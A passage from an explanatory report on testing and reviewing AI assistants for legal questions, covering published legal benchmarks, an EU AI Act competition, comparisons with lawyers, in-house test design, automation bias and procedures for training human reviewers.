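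The signal is useful even though three-quarters of the flagged answers turn out to be right. Reviewing the flagged answers leaves 30 errors, whereas reviewing 200 answers picked at random would have caught about 16 errors and left 64.

The 30 remaining errors raised too little doubt to be flagged, so they probably include most of the confident misreadings. Some may share a cause. If 20 of them come from one amended threshold that is missing from the prompt, the agency will give the same wrong answer to 20 people. Reviewing more answers may not help much. If the next 200 most doubtful answers contained 10 of the 30 errors, doubling the number of reviews would lower the error rate among the unreviewed answers only from 3.75% to 3.3%.

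The agency would not know any of these error rates unless it also checked some unflagged answers. A reviewer who checked a random sample of 100 from the 800 should expect to find about four errors.

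## Testing a system before relying on it

An agency can estimate these error rates before relying on an assistant by testing it on questions with known answers. Most buyers begin with published scores, which vary widely between tests. In tables dated between August and November 2026, the best models scored 88% on one legal test, 55% on another and 27% on a third. The gaps come mostly from differences in the tasks and in what counts as a correct answer.

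### What published scores count

LegalBench is a public collection of 162 tasks, written with legal experts, that mostly call for a short answer, such as whether a fact raises a certain legal issue. In Vals AI's *LegalBench* table of 13 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 came first with 88.56%. The top 50 entries are within five points of one another, and a November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 82.21%. With scores this close, the test can expose a very weak model but is little help in choosing between strong ones.

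Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* is closer to a lawyer's work. The model acts as an agent with web search, a case-law database and up to three hours per question. One sample question concerns a Virginia haulage company that leased two refrigerated trailers from a finance company. The cooling units failed, the manufacturer went bankrupt, and the haulier wants to stop paying rent. A complete answer has to identify the contract as a "finance lease", conclude that the haulier must keep paying, and explain why the finance company isn't responsible for the defects.

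Practising lawyers listed the required elements of an answer to each question, 9.35 on average, and a model judge checks them one by one. The partial-credit score is the share of elements a model gets right, weighted by importance. All-pass accuracy is the share of questions on which it gets every element right. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with a partial-credit score of 90.58% and an all-pass accuracy of 55.29% on 208 private questions.

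Every model scored lower, by 6 to 17 points, on questions that required it to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting court decisions or overlapping legal regimes. Questions on how regulations and agency guidance carry out a statute were the easiest type, with an all-pass accuracy of 37.8% across all models, compared with 28.4% for the whole test. These systems are therefore probably more reliable on a regulation that stands alone than on one that interacts with other laws, as the AI Act does in the gas case.

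Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, created a third test, the Legal Agent Benchmark. The model receives a folder of documents and has to produce finished work, such as a report on which contracts a takeover would affect. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis each run the test on 120 private tasks but score it differently. The table below also uses their results, *HLAB-Vals-1.1* and *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, as of late November and early December 2026.

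| Test | Top model | Accuracy or partial credit | All-pass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Claude Fable 5 | 88.56% | Not reported |
| Legal Research Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 90.58% | 55.29% |
| Harvey's benchmark, run by Vals AI | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.30% | 27.08% |
| Harvey's benchmark, run by Artificial Analysis | Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 20.8% |

Harvey's benchmark has the highest partial-credit scores in the table and the lowest all-pass accuracy. The leading score in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (July 2026) was 14.2%, but the tasks and scoring have since changed, so the rise to 20.8% doesn't measure progress.

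### From correct elements to a correct answer

Small error rates compound across the elements of an answer, as they do across the steps of applying a law. If an answer needs ten elements and a model gets each one right 94% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right only about 54% of the time.

The same calculation for Claude Opus 5, with 9.35 elements at 90.58% each, gives about 40%. The observed figure was 55%, so its errors probably cluster. A model that misses one element often misses others in the same answer, for instance because it misread the type of lease at the start. Part of the gap also arises because the number of elements per question ranges from 1 to 31, and short questions raise the average. If half the questions had three elements and half had fifteen, the expected all-pass accuracy would be about 48% even with independent errors.

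Long lists of criteria also explain much of the low scores on Harvey's benchmark. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* page describes a sample task with 57 criteria covering nine legal issues. A model with a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all 57 only about 12% of the time. Splitting one criterion into two can lower all-pass accuracy even though the work is the same, so all-pass figures from different tests should not be compared.

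Which score matters depends on how the answer will be used. Partial credit is a fair guide to how much work remains for a lawyer who wants a first draft and will check it. All-pass accuracy is a better measure for a manager who will act on the answer as it stands, although it treats a missing footnote and a missing exception alike.

### The EU AI Act challenge

The gas contractor question comes from the most relevant published test for users of the AI Act. Virgolin and colleagues wrote its 110 open-ended questions and ran it in mid-2026 as a competition for specialist assistants. They contacted about 50 companies, university labs and individuals, and five agreed to take part. The entrants saw the general rules and three example questions beforehand, but not the test questions.

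The three off-the-shelf baselines were GPT-5.5 with web search, GPT-5.5 with a basic retrieval program that supplied five excerpts from the Act, and an older search-based model from a company not named in the paper. Each question had up to five criteria, and GPT-5.4 judged every answer against them three times.

In "easy mode" a system answered a single question. In "hard mode" the question came after a scripted conversation about the Act. After the system's first answer, a simulated user objected, "Perhaps your answer contains hallucinations", and asked again, and only the second answer counted.

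| System | All-pass accuracy, easy mode | All-pass accuracy, hard mode | Expected provisions cited exactly, easy mode | Conciseness, easy mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 86.4% | 93.9% | 83.1% |
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 87.0% | 95.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieval (baseline) | 89.4% | 89.1% | 90.5% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search (baseline) | 89.1% | 84.8% | 89.7% | 67.9% |
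| Antifragile AI | 81.2% | 80.0% | 70.8% | 51.9% |
| Anonymous company | 80.6% | 85.2% | 67.7% | 39.6% |
| Older search-based model (baseline) | 70.9% | 76.7% | 53.6% | 51.1% |
| Anonymous university lab | 62.7% | 61.8% | 66.0% | 74.1% |

Only Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI beat all three baselines on the overall score in both modes. That score combines eight measures, including conciseness, tone and speed, so that one very low measure pulls down the total. Recalculated from the published easy-mode figures, it is about 92 for Pharos Labs, 87 for Ansvar AI and 84 for GPT-5.5 with retrieval. But the two products were no more likely than that baseline to give a fully correct answer. They lead mainly because their answers are shorter, with fewer unnecessary references and more exact citations. Those qualities are useful, but a buyer who mainly fears misreadings would have little reason to choose either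 product over GPT-5.5 with the text of the Act.

An answer that takes more than 100 seconds scores zero for speed, and if every answer were that slow, the overall score would also be zero. A system that always spent two minutes checking its sources would therefore come last, however accurate it was.

The pushback did little harm, and the weaker systems tended to improve, apparently because they used the second attempt to fix a poor first answer. Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI each got about three fewer questions right on all-pass accuracy, though their overall scores barely changed. The simulated user expressed only general doubt, and a real user who insists that a particular exemption applies would be a harder test.

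The gas contractor question was one of the most difficult. Eight systems each answered it in two modes, and each answer was judged three times. Of the 48 judgements, 39 were failures, usually because the answer left out the deployer's duties. Fifteen of the 16 answers omitted at least one expected provision from their references. Pharos Labs cited Articles 25(1) and 27(1) and Annex III point 2, but not Articles 6(2), 16 or 26. The question also had more criteria than most. Answers to questions that the test's writers rated hard failed about 31% of the time, compared with 17% for easy ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of criteria.

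Two other questions had even more failures, and the answer key may be wrong on both. One asks whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for a use listed in Annex III is high-risk. The key required a clear "no", so "not necessarily" counted as wrong, and 45 of 48 judgements were failures. The other, on systems that detect patterns in decisions, had 43 failures. As the gas case showed, Article 6(3) exempts such systems only if they pose no significant risk and do not profile people, so "not necessarily" seems the better answer. The scripted conversation in hard mode included the rule about profiling. Virgolin and colleagues concede that these failures may partly reflect the annotator's preference. Counting both answers as right would raise Pharos Labs from 98 correct answers to as many as 100.

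The regulatory affairs company regenold GmbH ran and paid for the challenge. One person wrote the answer key and a second reviewed it. Entrants could choose to become anonymous after seeing their results, and the two that did had the lowest overall scores. The answer key predates the July amendment, so a system that looked up the current law could have lost points.

### Comparisons with lawyers

A test score needs a human baseline, because lawyers make mistakes too. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared ChatGPT and three legal research products with lawyers from one American firm, who could use any tool except generative AI. Six large law firms helped write 200 questions. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them, giving half the marks for accuracy, 40% for the quality of the sources and 10% for presentation. The AI products scored 74% to 78%, and the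 lawyers scored 69%.

The lawyers did better on four of the ten question types and had fewer answers that scored zero. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers' shorter answers lost partial credit by leaving out elements the answer key required. If that is right, some of the gap reflects style. Scores fell by an average of 14 points on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's did not.

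Some of the report's figures are inconsistent. In the report, the AI products outscored the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and where the lawyers did better, they led by an average of 9. These results would put the AI products about 21 points ahead overall, but the overall scores differ by only 5 to 9 points. The 31 points may come from comparing the lawyers with the best product on each question. A buyer who sees such a figure in an advertisement should ask how the company calculated it.

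Toohey (2026), in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, reports a later experiment with stronger opponents. Sixteen law professors answered 40 questions on contract law and then compared answers without knowing which came from a model. They preferred the model's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. According to Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat*, they also flagged the models' answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often than their colleagues'. Because the judges were experts, this is good evidence that the models' answers were more than fluent. However, contract doctrine is much more stable than a regulation amended in July. The study also measured preference, so a convincing answer with a subtle error could still have won.

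### How a test can mislead

A model's training data may include the test questions. Many tasks in LegalBench have been public for years, and several models were less accurate when researchers changed the numbers in well-known tax questions. Private questions reduce this risk. Vals AI keeps the 208 test questions of Legal Research Bench secret, but it licenses another 200 of the same kind, which a developer could use to prepare a model for the test.

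Answer keys contain errors, as did the U.S. government's survey of unemployment law. Before releasing the current version of its benchmark, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no model could have met. Under all-pass scoring, one such criterion makes a whole task impossible to pass, so this may have affected up to 17 of the 120 tasks. One LegalBench question asks where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements, without specifying which notice. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. An answer that put Rule 5 first and also mentioned Rule 4 was marked wrong.

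Model judges are cheap and fairly good. On Legal Research Bench, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of three human experts 87.4% of the time, compared with 83.4% for individual experts. All-pass scoring compounds the judge's errors as well as the model's. If 87.4% applied separately to each of nine elements, the judge would match the experts on all nine only about 30% of the time. The judge's disagreements with the experts probably cluster too, so the true figure should be higher. Still, a gap of a few points between two models may be due to the judge. In the AI Act challenge, a person reviewed 50 of the judge's decisions and agreed with all of them, but a sample that small is still consistent with an error rate of several per cent.

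Checking a document against a list of required elements doesn't reveal false statements that the system added. Artificial Analysis checks every document produced in Harvey's benchmark for material hallucinations and gives no credit if it finds one. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, the highest share among the 15 leading entries, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored 8.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 0.06 and came second with a score of 15.0%. In Vals AI's table, which lacks this check, Astra had a similar score, 16.25%, but ranked twelfth. The two organisations also use different judges and software, so the check is only part of the reason for the difference in rank.

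Sellers can choose to keep their products out of published tests. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing from Vals AI's comparison with lawyers. The rules allowed companies to withdraw before publication, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. Published results therefore come disproportionately from companies that were content with them. A product's absence doesn't prove that it is bad, but a buyer can reasonably ask the seller whether it has withdrawn from a test, and why.

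### Who should run the tests

Companies that sell these tools also choose how to test them. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, *PNAS*, July 2026) describes a dispute over a research tool from Thomson Reuters. An academic study found hallucinations in 33% of the tool's answers, and the company replied that its internal tests showed an error rate of about 10%. The gap may come from different test questions, but outsiders cannot check because the company did not publish the ones it used. Another company, Paxton AI, advertised more than 94% accuracy on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The task was to recognise whether one case explicitly overruled another, which is so easy that simple word-counting programs get nearly every answer right.

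Guha and colleagues examine four groups that could run public tests and find a conflict or a shortage in each.

| Who runs the test | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Money, technical skill and access to the product | An interest in favourable questions and selective reporting |
| Law firms and other buyers | Knowledge of real questions | A reason to keep useful results from competitors |
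| Academics | Independence and sound methods | Little money, limited access to products, and pressure to publish the questions |
| Public bodies | A duty to the whole public | Little technical expertise or funding |

The researchers recommend different testing arrangements for different budgets. For a large budget, they point to the US government's long-running tests of face recognition as an example. They suggest industry consortia for a medium budget and small academic grants for a low one. Testing is harder in law than in medicine, since the answer to a question about eviction may vary by county and change from year to year. Some of the researchers have worked with AI companies, but their conclusions don't favour sellers.

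When it went to press, the paper criticised the lack of a public benchmark for legal research questions. Legal Research Bench and Harvey's benchmark now partly fill that gap, although companies run both. Vals AI acknowledged a customer relationship with at least one participant in its comparison with lawyers. Companies are also starting to build tests with governments. In November 2026, *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) announced a test of 19 models on 1,860 scenarios in Singapore law, which Scale AI built with a government agency. Among other things, the test checks whether a model recognises that facts are missing.

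### How many questions a test needs

Public tests don't cover an organisation's own questions, so anyone who intends to rely on a system should run their own test. A small test gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. For example, the 98 correct answers out of 110 in the AI Act challenge are compatible with a true accuracy of about 82% to 94%.

| Test result | True accuracy compatible with it |
|---|---|
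| 23 right of 25 | 75% to 98% |
| 45 right of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 98 right of 110 | 82% to 94% |
| 360 right of 400 | 87% to 93% |
| 30 right of 30 | At least 90% |
| 300 right of 300 | At least 99% |

These are 95% confidence ranges. When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the highest error rate that is still plausible. A system that makes no errors in 300 cases could therefore still have an error rate of about 1%, or one wrong answer for every hundred people who ask.

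A short test can more easily justify rejecting a system than approving one. If an office can tolerate an error rate of 2% and finds four errors in the first 30 cases, it can stop testing and reject the system, because a system with a 2% error rate would make four or more errors only about three times in a thousand. But 30 correct answers don't show that the error rate is below 2%.

Results for subgroups need the same caution. In Legal Research Bench, Muse Spark 1.2 tied for first place in immigration law with 54.5%. That is six of eleven questions, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 28% to 79%. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* has 262 questions, so it is a much better guide to that field. Claude Fable 5.1 led it with 75.44% in October 2026.

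To compare two systems, it helps to give both the same questions and look only at those that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose there are 17 such questions out of 110, and the first system is right on 12 of them. Its lead of about six percentage points could be due to chance, because two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven.

### A procedure for an in-house test

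A compliance team that wants to use an assistant for questions about the AI Act could proceed as follows.

1. Write down who will ask the questions, what they will do with the answers and which errors would be serious. Set the pass mark before seeing any results.
2. Collect 100 to 150 real questions from past emails and files, with personal details removed but the clutter left in. Include routine questions, exceptions, cases with missing facts, questions that depend on several laws, points the law leaves open, and some that turn on the latest amendment. Do not publish them or show them to the seller.
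3. Have two people who know the law write the answers separately, then settle their differences. List the elements that every correct answer must contain, and date the key. Where the right answer is "it depends", make that the required answer.
4. Test the exact product, settings and document collection that staff will use. Ask each question more than once.
5. Give the same questions to a general-purpose model supplied with the text of the law, and if possible to a colleague working without AI. In the AI Act challenge, this kind of baseline was as accurate as the best specialist product.
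6. Remove the names of the systems before grading. If a model does the grading, have a person check a random sample of its decisions, including the passes.
7. Record all-pass accuracy, partial credit, wrong or unsupported citations, false additions, and how often the system declined to answer. Count serious errors separately.
8. For a few dozen cases, change the rule in the supplied text and see whether the answer changes with it.
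9. When a system disagrees with the key, reread the law before marking it wrong, and correct the key for every system if it was at fault. Spot-check some apparently correct answers as well, or the corrections will only ever raise scores.

If the test has a larger share of hard questions than the team normally receives, the overall score will underestimate how often the system is right in practice. Weighting the scores for routine and hard questions by their real shares corrects this. For example, if a fifth of the real questions are hard, a system that gets 98% of routine questions and 70% of hard ones right will be right about 92% of the time. The 70% still matters, because staff may use the assistant mainly for hard questions.

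Running the test is cheap compared with writing it. Claude Opus 5 cost an average of about $6.76 per question on Legal Research Bench, and at that rate three runs of 110 questions would cost about $2,200. Writing the answer key may take two lawyers several weeks. A third of the questions are worth keeping in reserve, because a team that adjusts its prompts until the system passes has in effect trained it on the test.

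The result applies only to the version of the system tested. A seller can replace the underlying model without changing the product's name, and an amendment to the regulations can make both the answer key and the document collection out of date. The team should rerun the test after either change and add questions based on any misreadings staff have found since the last run.

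## Reviewing the model's answers, and training the reviewers

A system that passes a careful test will still give some wrong answers, and the test can't show which ones. The usual safeguard is to have a person check each answer before anyone acts on it. How much this helps depends on how many errors the person finds, and few researchers have measured that for legal work.

### What a human check catches

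Errors of commission are false statements in the answer, such as an invented case or a misquoted threshold. A reviewer can find them by comparing the answer with the source. Errors of omission, such as a missing exception, leave nothing in the answer to check. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. For the gas contractor this can be quick, because the exception for Annex III point 2 is in Article 27(1) itself. Exceptions in another article or another law take more work to find.

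The best detection figures come from medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and others, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The reviewing physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors and missed omissions about as often as false statements. Lawyers may do better because they have an authoritative text to check answers against. But Williams found no body of evidence on how often people catch AI errors in legal work, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have planted misreadings in legal answers and counted how many reviewers found.

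Reviewers can miss even errors that a simple lookup would expose. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a filing that cited non-existent cases. Neither the lawyer nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on the cases in an order that an appeal court later vacated. Written policies don't always prevent this. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which Williams discusses, a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the law firm's policy required independent verification of AI output.

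### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It does the most harm when someone accepts a wrong answer to a question they would have answered correctly alone. GIPA's *The evidence underneath* describes an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which nearly 1,400 people solved reasoning puzzles with an AI available. They consulted it on more than half the puzzles. Their accuracy rose 25 points when the AI was right and fell 15 points when it was wrong.

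On those figures, using the AI raises overall accuracy as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time. This may be why the habit is hard to break. A reviewer who trusts a system that is right 90% of the time will nearly always be right to do so, but will miss the errors in the other 10% of answers, which are the only ones that needed a reviewer.

As the gas case showed, a conclusion can be wrong even when its citation is accurate, so checking citations can give reviewers a false sense of protection against automation bias. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that a summary made up entirely of statements from the source can still reverse the source's meaning by leaving something out. Good software exists for checking citations, but the reviewer still has to work out whether the whole provision, with its definitions and exceptions, leads to this conclusion on these facts.

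### Checking legal requirements with an AI's help

The closest test of this kind of review comes from debt collection. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the creditor can ask for a default judgment. The Los Angeles Superior Court receives up to 30,000 of these requests a year in debt-collection cases, and its attorneys have about four minutes to check each one against more than a dozen requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether.

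The researchers then built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and quotes the passages in the case file that support its answer. They randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case.

| Who checked | Average accuracy across seven requirements |
|---|---|
| Students alone | 88% |
| Assistant alone | 93% |
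| Students with the assistant | 94% |

Students with the assistant were also 26% faster on the average requirement. The gains were largest where the evidence was scattered across many pages. For example, accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on whether the creditor had proved the date of the last payment and sued within four years of it.

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted some in cases that students working alone got right. Their accuracy was only about one point higher than the assistant's, a difference that could be due to chance, so they must also have overruled quite a few correct recommendations. Human review can add errors as well as remove them, and an organisation that counts only the corrections will overestimate how much it helps.

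The study is a limited guide to regulatory work. Its errors arose naturally, so there were few serious ones to find. Lawyers had broken the statute into requirements beforehand, so the students had to find facts in a file but not work out what the law meant. The court's own staff have more experience than the students but less time.

The quotations may have helped because they led the students back to the file. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment with 206 law students, compared two ways of helping people read a legal complaint. Highlighting passages in the original text cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, according to Worledge and colleagues. AI-written summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

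### The Colorado unemployment trial

Staff can like a tool that does not improve their work. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested one with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment. Adjudicators, the officials who decide claims, send follow-up questions when a worker's account of leaving a job is incomplete or conflicts with the employer's. The researchers trained one small model to suggest topics for these questions and another to draft them. Both were versions of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from 2024 that the department could run without sending claims data elsewhere.

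Eight adjudicators wrote 788 questionnaires for 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. They alternated between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, starting with one or the other at random. Six quality reviewers then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them. Some pairs included the questionnaire that the department had originally sent, or one that the model wrote alone.

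All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which is indistinguishable from zero. It sped up some easy claims, but on complex ones, editing the draft took as much time as the tool saved in writing it. The average questionnaire grew from 3.8 to 4.3 questions.

| Questionnaires compared | Comparisons | Quality reviewers' preference |
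|---|---|---|
| With the tool and without it | 750 | No significant difference |
| Model alone and the original | 90 | Model 54%, original 31%, no preference for the rest |
| Adjudicators without the tool and the original | 105 | Adjudicators 56%, original 26% |
| With the tool and model alone | 202 | Strong preference for those written with the tool |

The second and third rows show why comparing the model with past work was misleading. The model appeared to beat the department's old questionnaires, although with only 90 comparisons the difference could be due to chance. The adjudicators beat them by about as much without any AI. The researchers suggest that the participants may have been unusually skilled, that they had no backlog to clear, or that people take more care when they know they are being studied. An agency that compared the tool only with its old files would have credited the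 tool with an improvement its staff could achieve without it.

The tool did seem to help two adjudicators who said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Their unaided questionnaires were worse than their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used the tool. This is promising for new staff, but two people are a very small sample.

The adjudicators sent 22% of the model's drafts unedited and almost never discarded one completely. Magesh and colleagues found no evidence of automation bias in this pattern. That seems fair, but a reviewer can edit a draft without noticing that it is wrong. The researchers did not plant mistakes, so the trial could not measure whether the adjudicators would have spotted a question that rested on a misreading of Colorado law. It also did not measure whether the final eligibility decisions were correct, how many rounds of questions each claim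 needed, how long claims took or how many people appealed. A current model would probably draft better questions, though staff might still spend as long editing them.

### Law students with AI tools

Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota has helped run several randomised trials of AI in realistic legal assignments. In the first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), law students given GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

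*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports the next trial, which used two newer tools: o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources before answering. The 127 students completed six assignments, such as analysing a complaint and writing a persuasive letter. The figures below are from LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025).

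| Compared with no AI | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, on the four assignments that improved | 10% to 28% higher | 8% to 15% higher |
| Time, on five of the six assignments | 12% to 28% less | 14% to 37% less |
| Hallucinations found in all the students' work | 11 | 3 |

Students using Vincent AI submitted about as much invented content as students with no AI, so retrieval seems to have removed most of that risk, but it did not make the work more accurate overall. Accuracy improved clearly only when students used o1-preview to analyse a single document supplied with the assignment, and Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that Vincent AI lowered accuracy on one task.

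The gains were mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, although o1-preview also deepened the analysis in three assignments. A clear, well-organised memo is easier for reviewers to check, but it also looks more trustworthy, even though its conclusion may be no more likely to be correct. Both tools date from 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer errors.

### A review procedure

The order of the steps matters, because a reviewer who reads the model's conclusion first will tend to read the law in its light.

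1. Read the operative provision, the one that creates the duty or right, in the official text before opening the model's answer. Write down a provisional conclusion, even if it is only "probably yes".
2. Look up the definition of each term that the conclusion depends on. Check every exception, including those in provisions that refer back to this one.
3. Check the date of the text against the date of the facts, and when the particular duty starts to apply.
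4. Rebuild the chain from fact to rule. For each condition, write down the sentence of law that contains it and the fact in the file that meets it.
5. Mark any condition that has no fact beside it and find out who can supply the fact.
6. Now open the model's answer and compare it with the chain. Settle each difference by going back to the text, not by asking the model whether it is sure.
7. Record the disagreement, who was right, and what kind of error it was.

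Suppose a model tells the gas contractor that Article 27(1) obliges it to carry out an impact assessment. The reviewer's notes might look like this:

| Condition | Source | Fact in the file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is high-risk | Article 6(2) and Annex III | None on what the system does | Open, ask the contractor |
| The contractor is a private entity providing public services | Article 27(1) | It runs the region's gas supply for the local government | Seems met |
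| The exception for Annex III point 2 does not apply | Article 27(1), same sentence | None on what the system does | Open, same question |
| The duty has started | The July 2026 amendment | The contractor is asking in December 2026 | Not until 2 December 2027 |

The notes show that the model's answer is premature and that one question to the contractor could settle two rows. They also give a second reviewer something to check besides the finished prose.

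Evidence supports only parts of this procedure. Working through fixed requirements with quotations resembles the method that helped the Los Angeles students. Writing down a conclusion before looking at the model's answer is a sensible precaution against automation bias, but it rests on judgement rather than evidence. The procedure is also slow. The research assistants who checked the Los Angeles cases without AI took 14 minutes per case on average, more than three times as long as the court's attorneys have.

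### Full review, samples, second models and double answers

Few organisations can afford the whole procedure for every answer, so they have to choose where to spend the time.

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every answer | Every answer gets a check | Attention fades when most answers are right | High, and grows with the number of answers |
| A person reviews a random sample | Estimates the error rate and reveals repeated errors | Leaves errors outside the sample in place | Low |
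| A second model checks every answer | Fast and cheap enough for large volumes | Weak on omissions, and may share the first model's misreadings | Very low, plus time spent on false alarms |
| Two blind answers to each question | Reveals omissions, because one answer may include what the other left out | Shared errors produce false agreement | Highest, since someone does all the work again |

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) offers a simple way to work out when a full review is worthwhile. In its example, checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes, and a missed error wastes ten hours. A full check saves time if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error, assuming the check finds every error. If reviewers find only a third of them, as the physicians did at best, the break-even rate is 13.5%. A misreading that could lead to a large fine is far worse than losing ten hours, so such questions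 justify a full review even when errors are rare.

Random sampling is best at finding misreadings that recur. If one misreading affects 3% of answers, a random sample of 100 will contain at least one example about 95% of the time. If the reviewer would recognise it only one time in three, the chance of discovering it falls to 63%. Sampling can also complement automatic flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of American food-stamp payments. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing only the flagged cases, and 25 reached it by adding ordinary reviews, which also catch errors the AI did not flag. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the same reasoning applies to legal answers.

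Most of the evidence on using a second model to check the first comes from other fields. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He did not count false alarms, which would probably increase when several systems report problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found the same weakness in models that checked AI-written clinical notes. It tested five kinds of remedy, including rewording the prompt and taking several votes, but none made the models usable for finding omissions.

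A checking model also has to read the source. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts that each contained one wrong figure. It caught none without a lookup, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The prompt should therefore include the full provisions and ask the model to compare each sentence of the answer with them. A person should still look for omissions. Wrong interpretations are harder to find than wrong figures, so a checking model should not be expected to catch every error in legal analysis.

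Blind double answers are the most expensive method, but the Los Angeles results suggest how well they could work. Students alone were wrong on about 12% of requirements and the assistant on about 7%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on less than 1% of requirements, and they would disagree on about 17%, which a third person could then settle. Real errors overlap, so more than 1% would go undetected. Worledge and colleagues used a version of this method to build their answer key, with three people checking each case separately and the majority deciding. Apparently no one has compared blind double answers with ordinary review on questions of legal interpretation.

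A reasonable approach is to fully review answers that could cause serious harm, have a second model check the rest, and review a random sample of all answers, including those that raised no flag. Blind double answers can be reserved for the few questions that many later decisions will depend on.

### Training the reviewers

Training has to start with the law. A reviewer who doesn't know that Article 6(3) never exempts a system that profiles people won't notice when an answer leaves this out. Worledge and colleagues designed an 80-minute session with an attorney from the court. It covered the statutory requirements using examples from real files. The students then practised on acceptable and defective cases, asked questions and received printed notes to use while they worked. Both groups attended, so the trial could not measure how much the training contributed.

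Reviewers also need to know how their own system tends to fail. Williams criticises institutions for using training as a substitute for evidence, since courses tell lawyers to learn a tool's limits when nobody has measured them. An in-house test can give reviewers an error rate for each type of question. There is a little evidence that reviewers check more when they are told the error rate is higher. In *Counting the Bandages*, a model acting as reviewer made more checks as the true error rate it was given rose.

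The most useful exercise is probably practice on answers with planted errors. A trainer could take 20 real answers, put a different misreading into each of six, and leave the rest correct. At least two of the six should be omissions. The score should count correct answers that the trainee rejected as well as errors found, because a trainee who rejects everything finds every error. Feedback should come immediately and point to the sentence of the law that shows whether the answer is correct. No trial has tested this method for legal AI. John and colleagues found an ambiguous link between encountering invented citations and checking more often, which is only weak support.

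Seeding errors into normal work also lets a supervisor estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose a supervisor seeds 30 errors into a month's answers, and the reviewers find 21 of them, or 70%, along with 14 real errors. If seeded and real errors are equally hard to find, there were about 20 real errors and the reviewers missed about six. The margin is wide, because finding 21 out of 30 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 51% to 85%, which would mean between two and 14 missed errors. The supervisor has to keep a list of the seeded answers and make sure that none of them reaches a client.

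### Keeping the skill

Reviewers who no longer answer questions themselves may gradually lose the ability to judge answers. Cline (2026) argues in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer* that lawyers build expertise by drafting, coming across related material during research, and making judgements under uncertainty, and that AI first drafts disrupt all three. The argument is plausible, but the experiments conflict.

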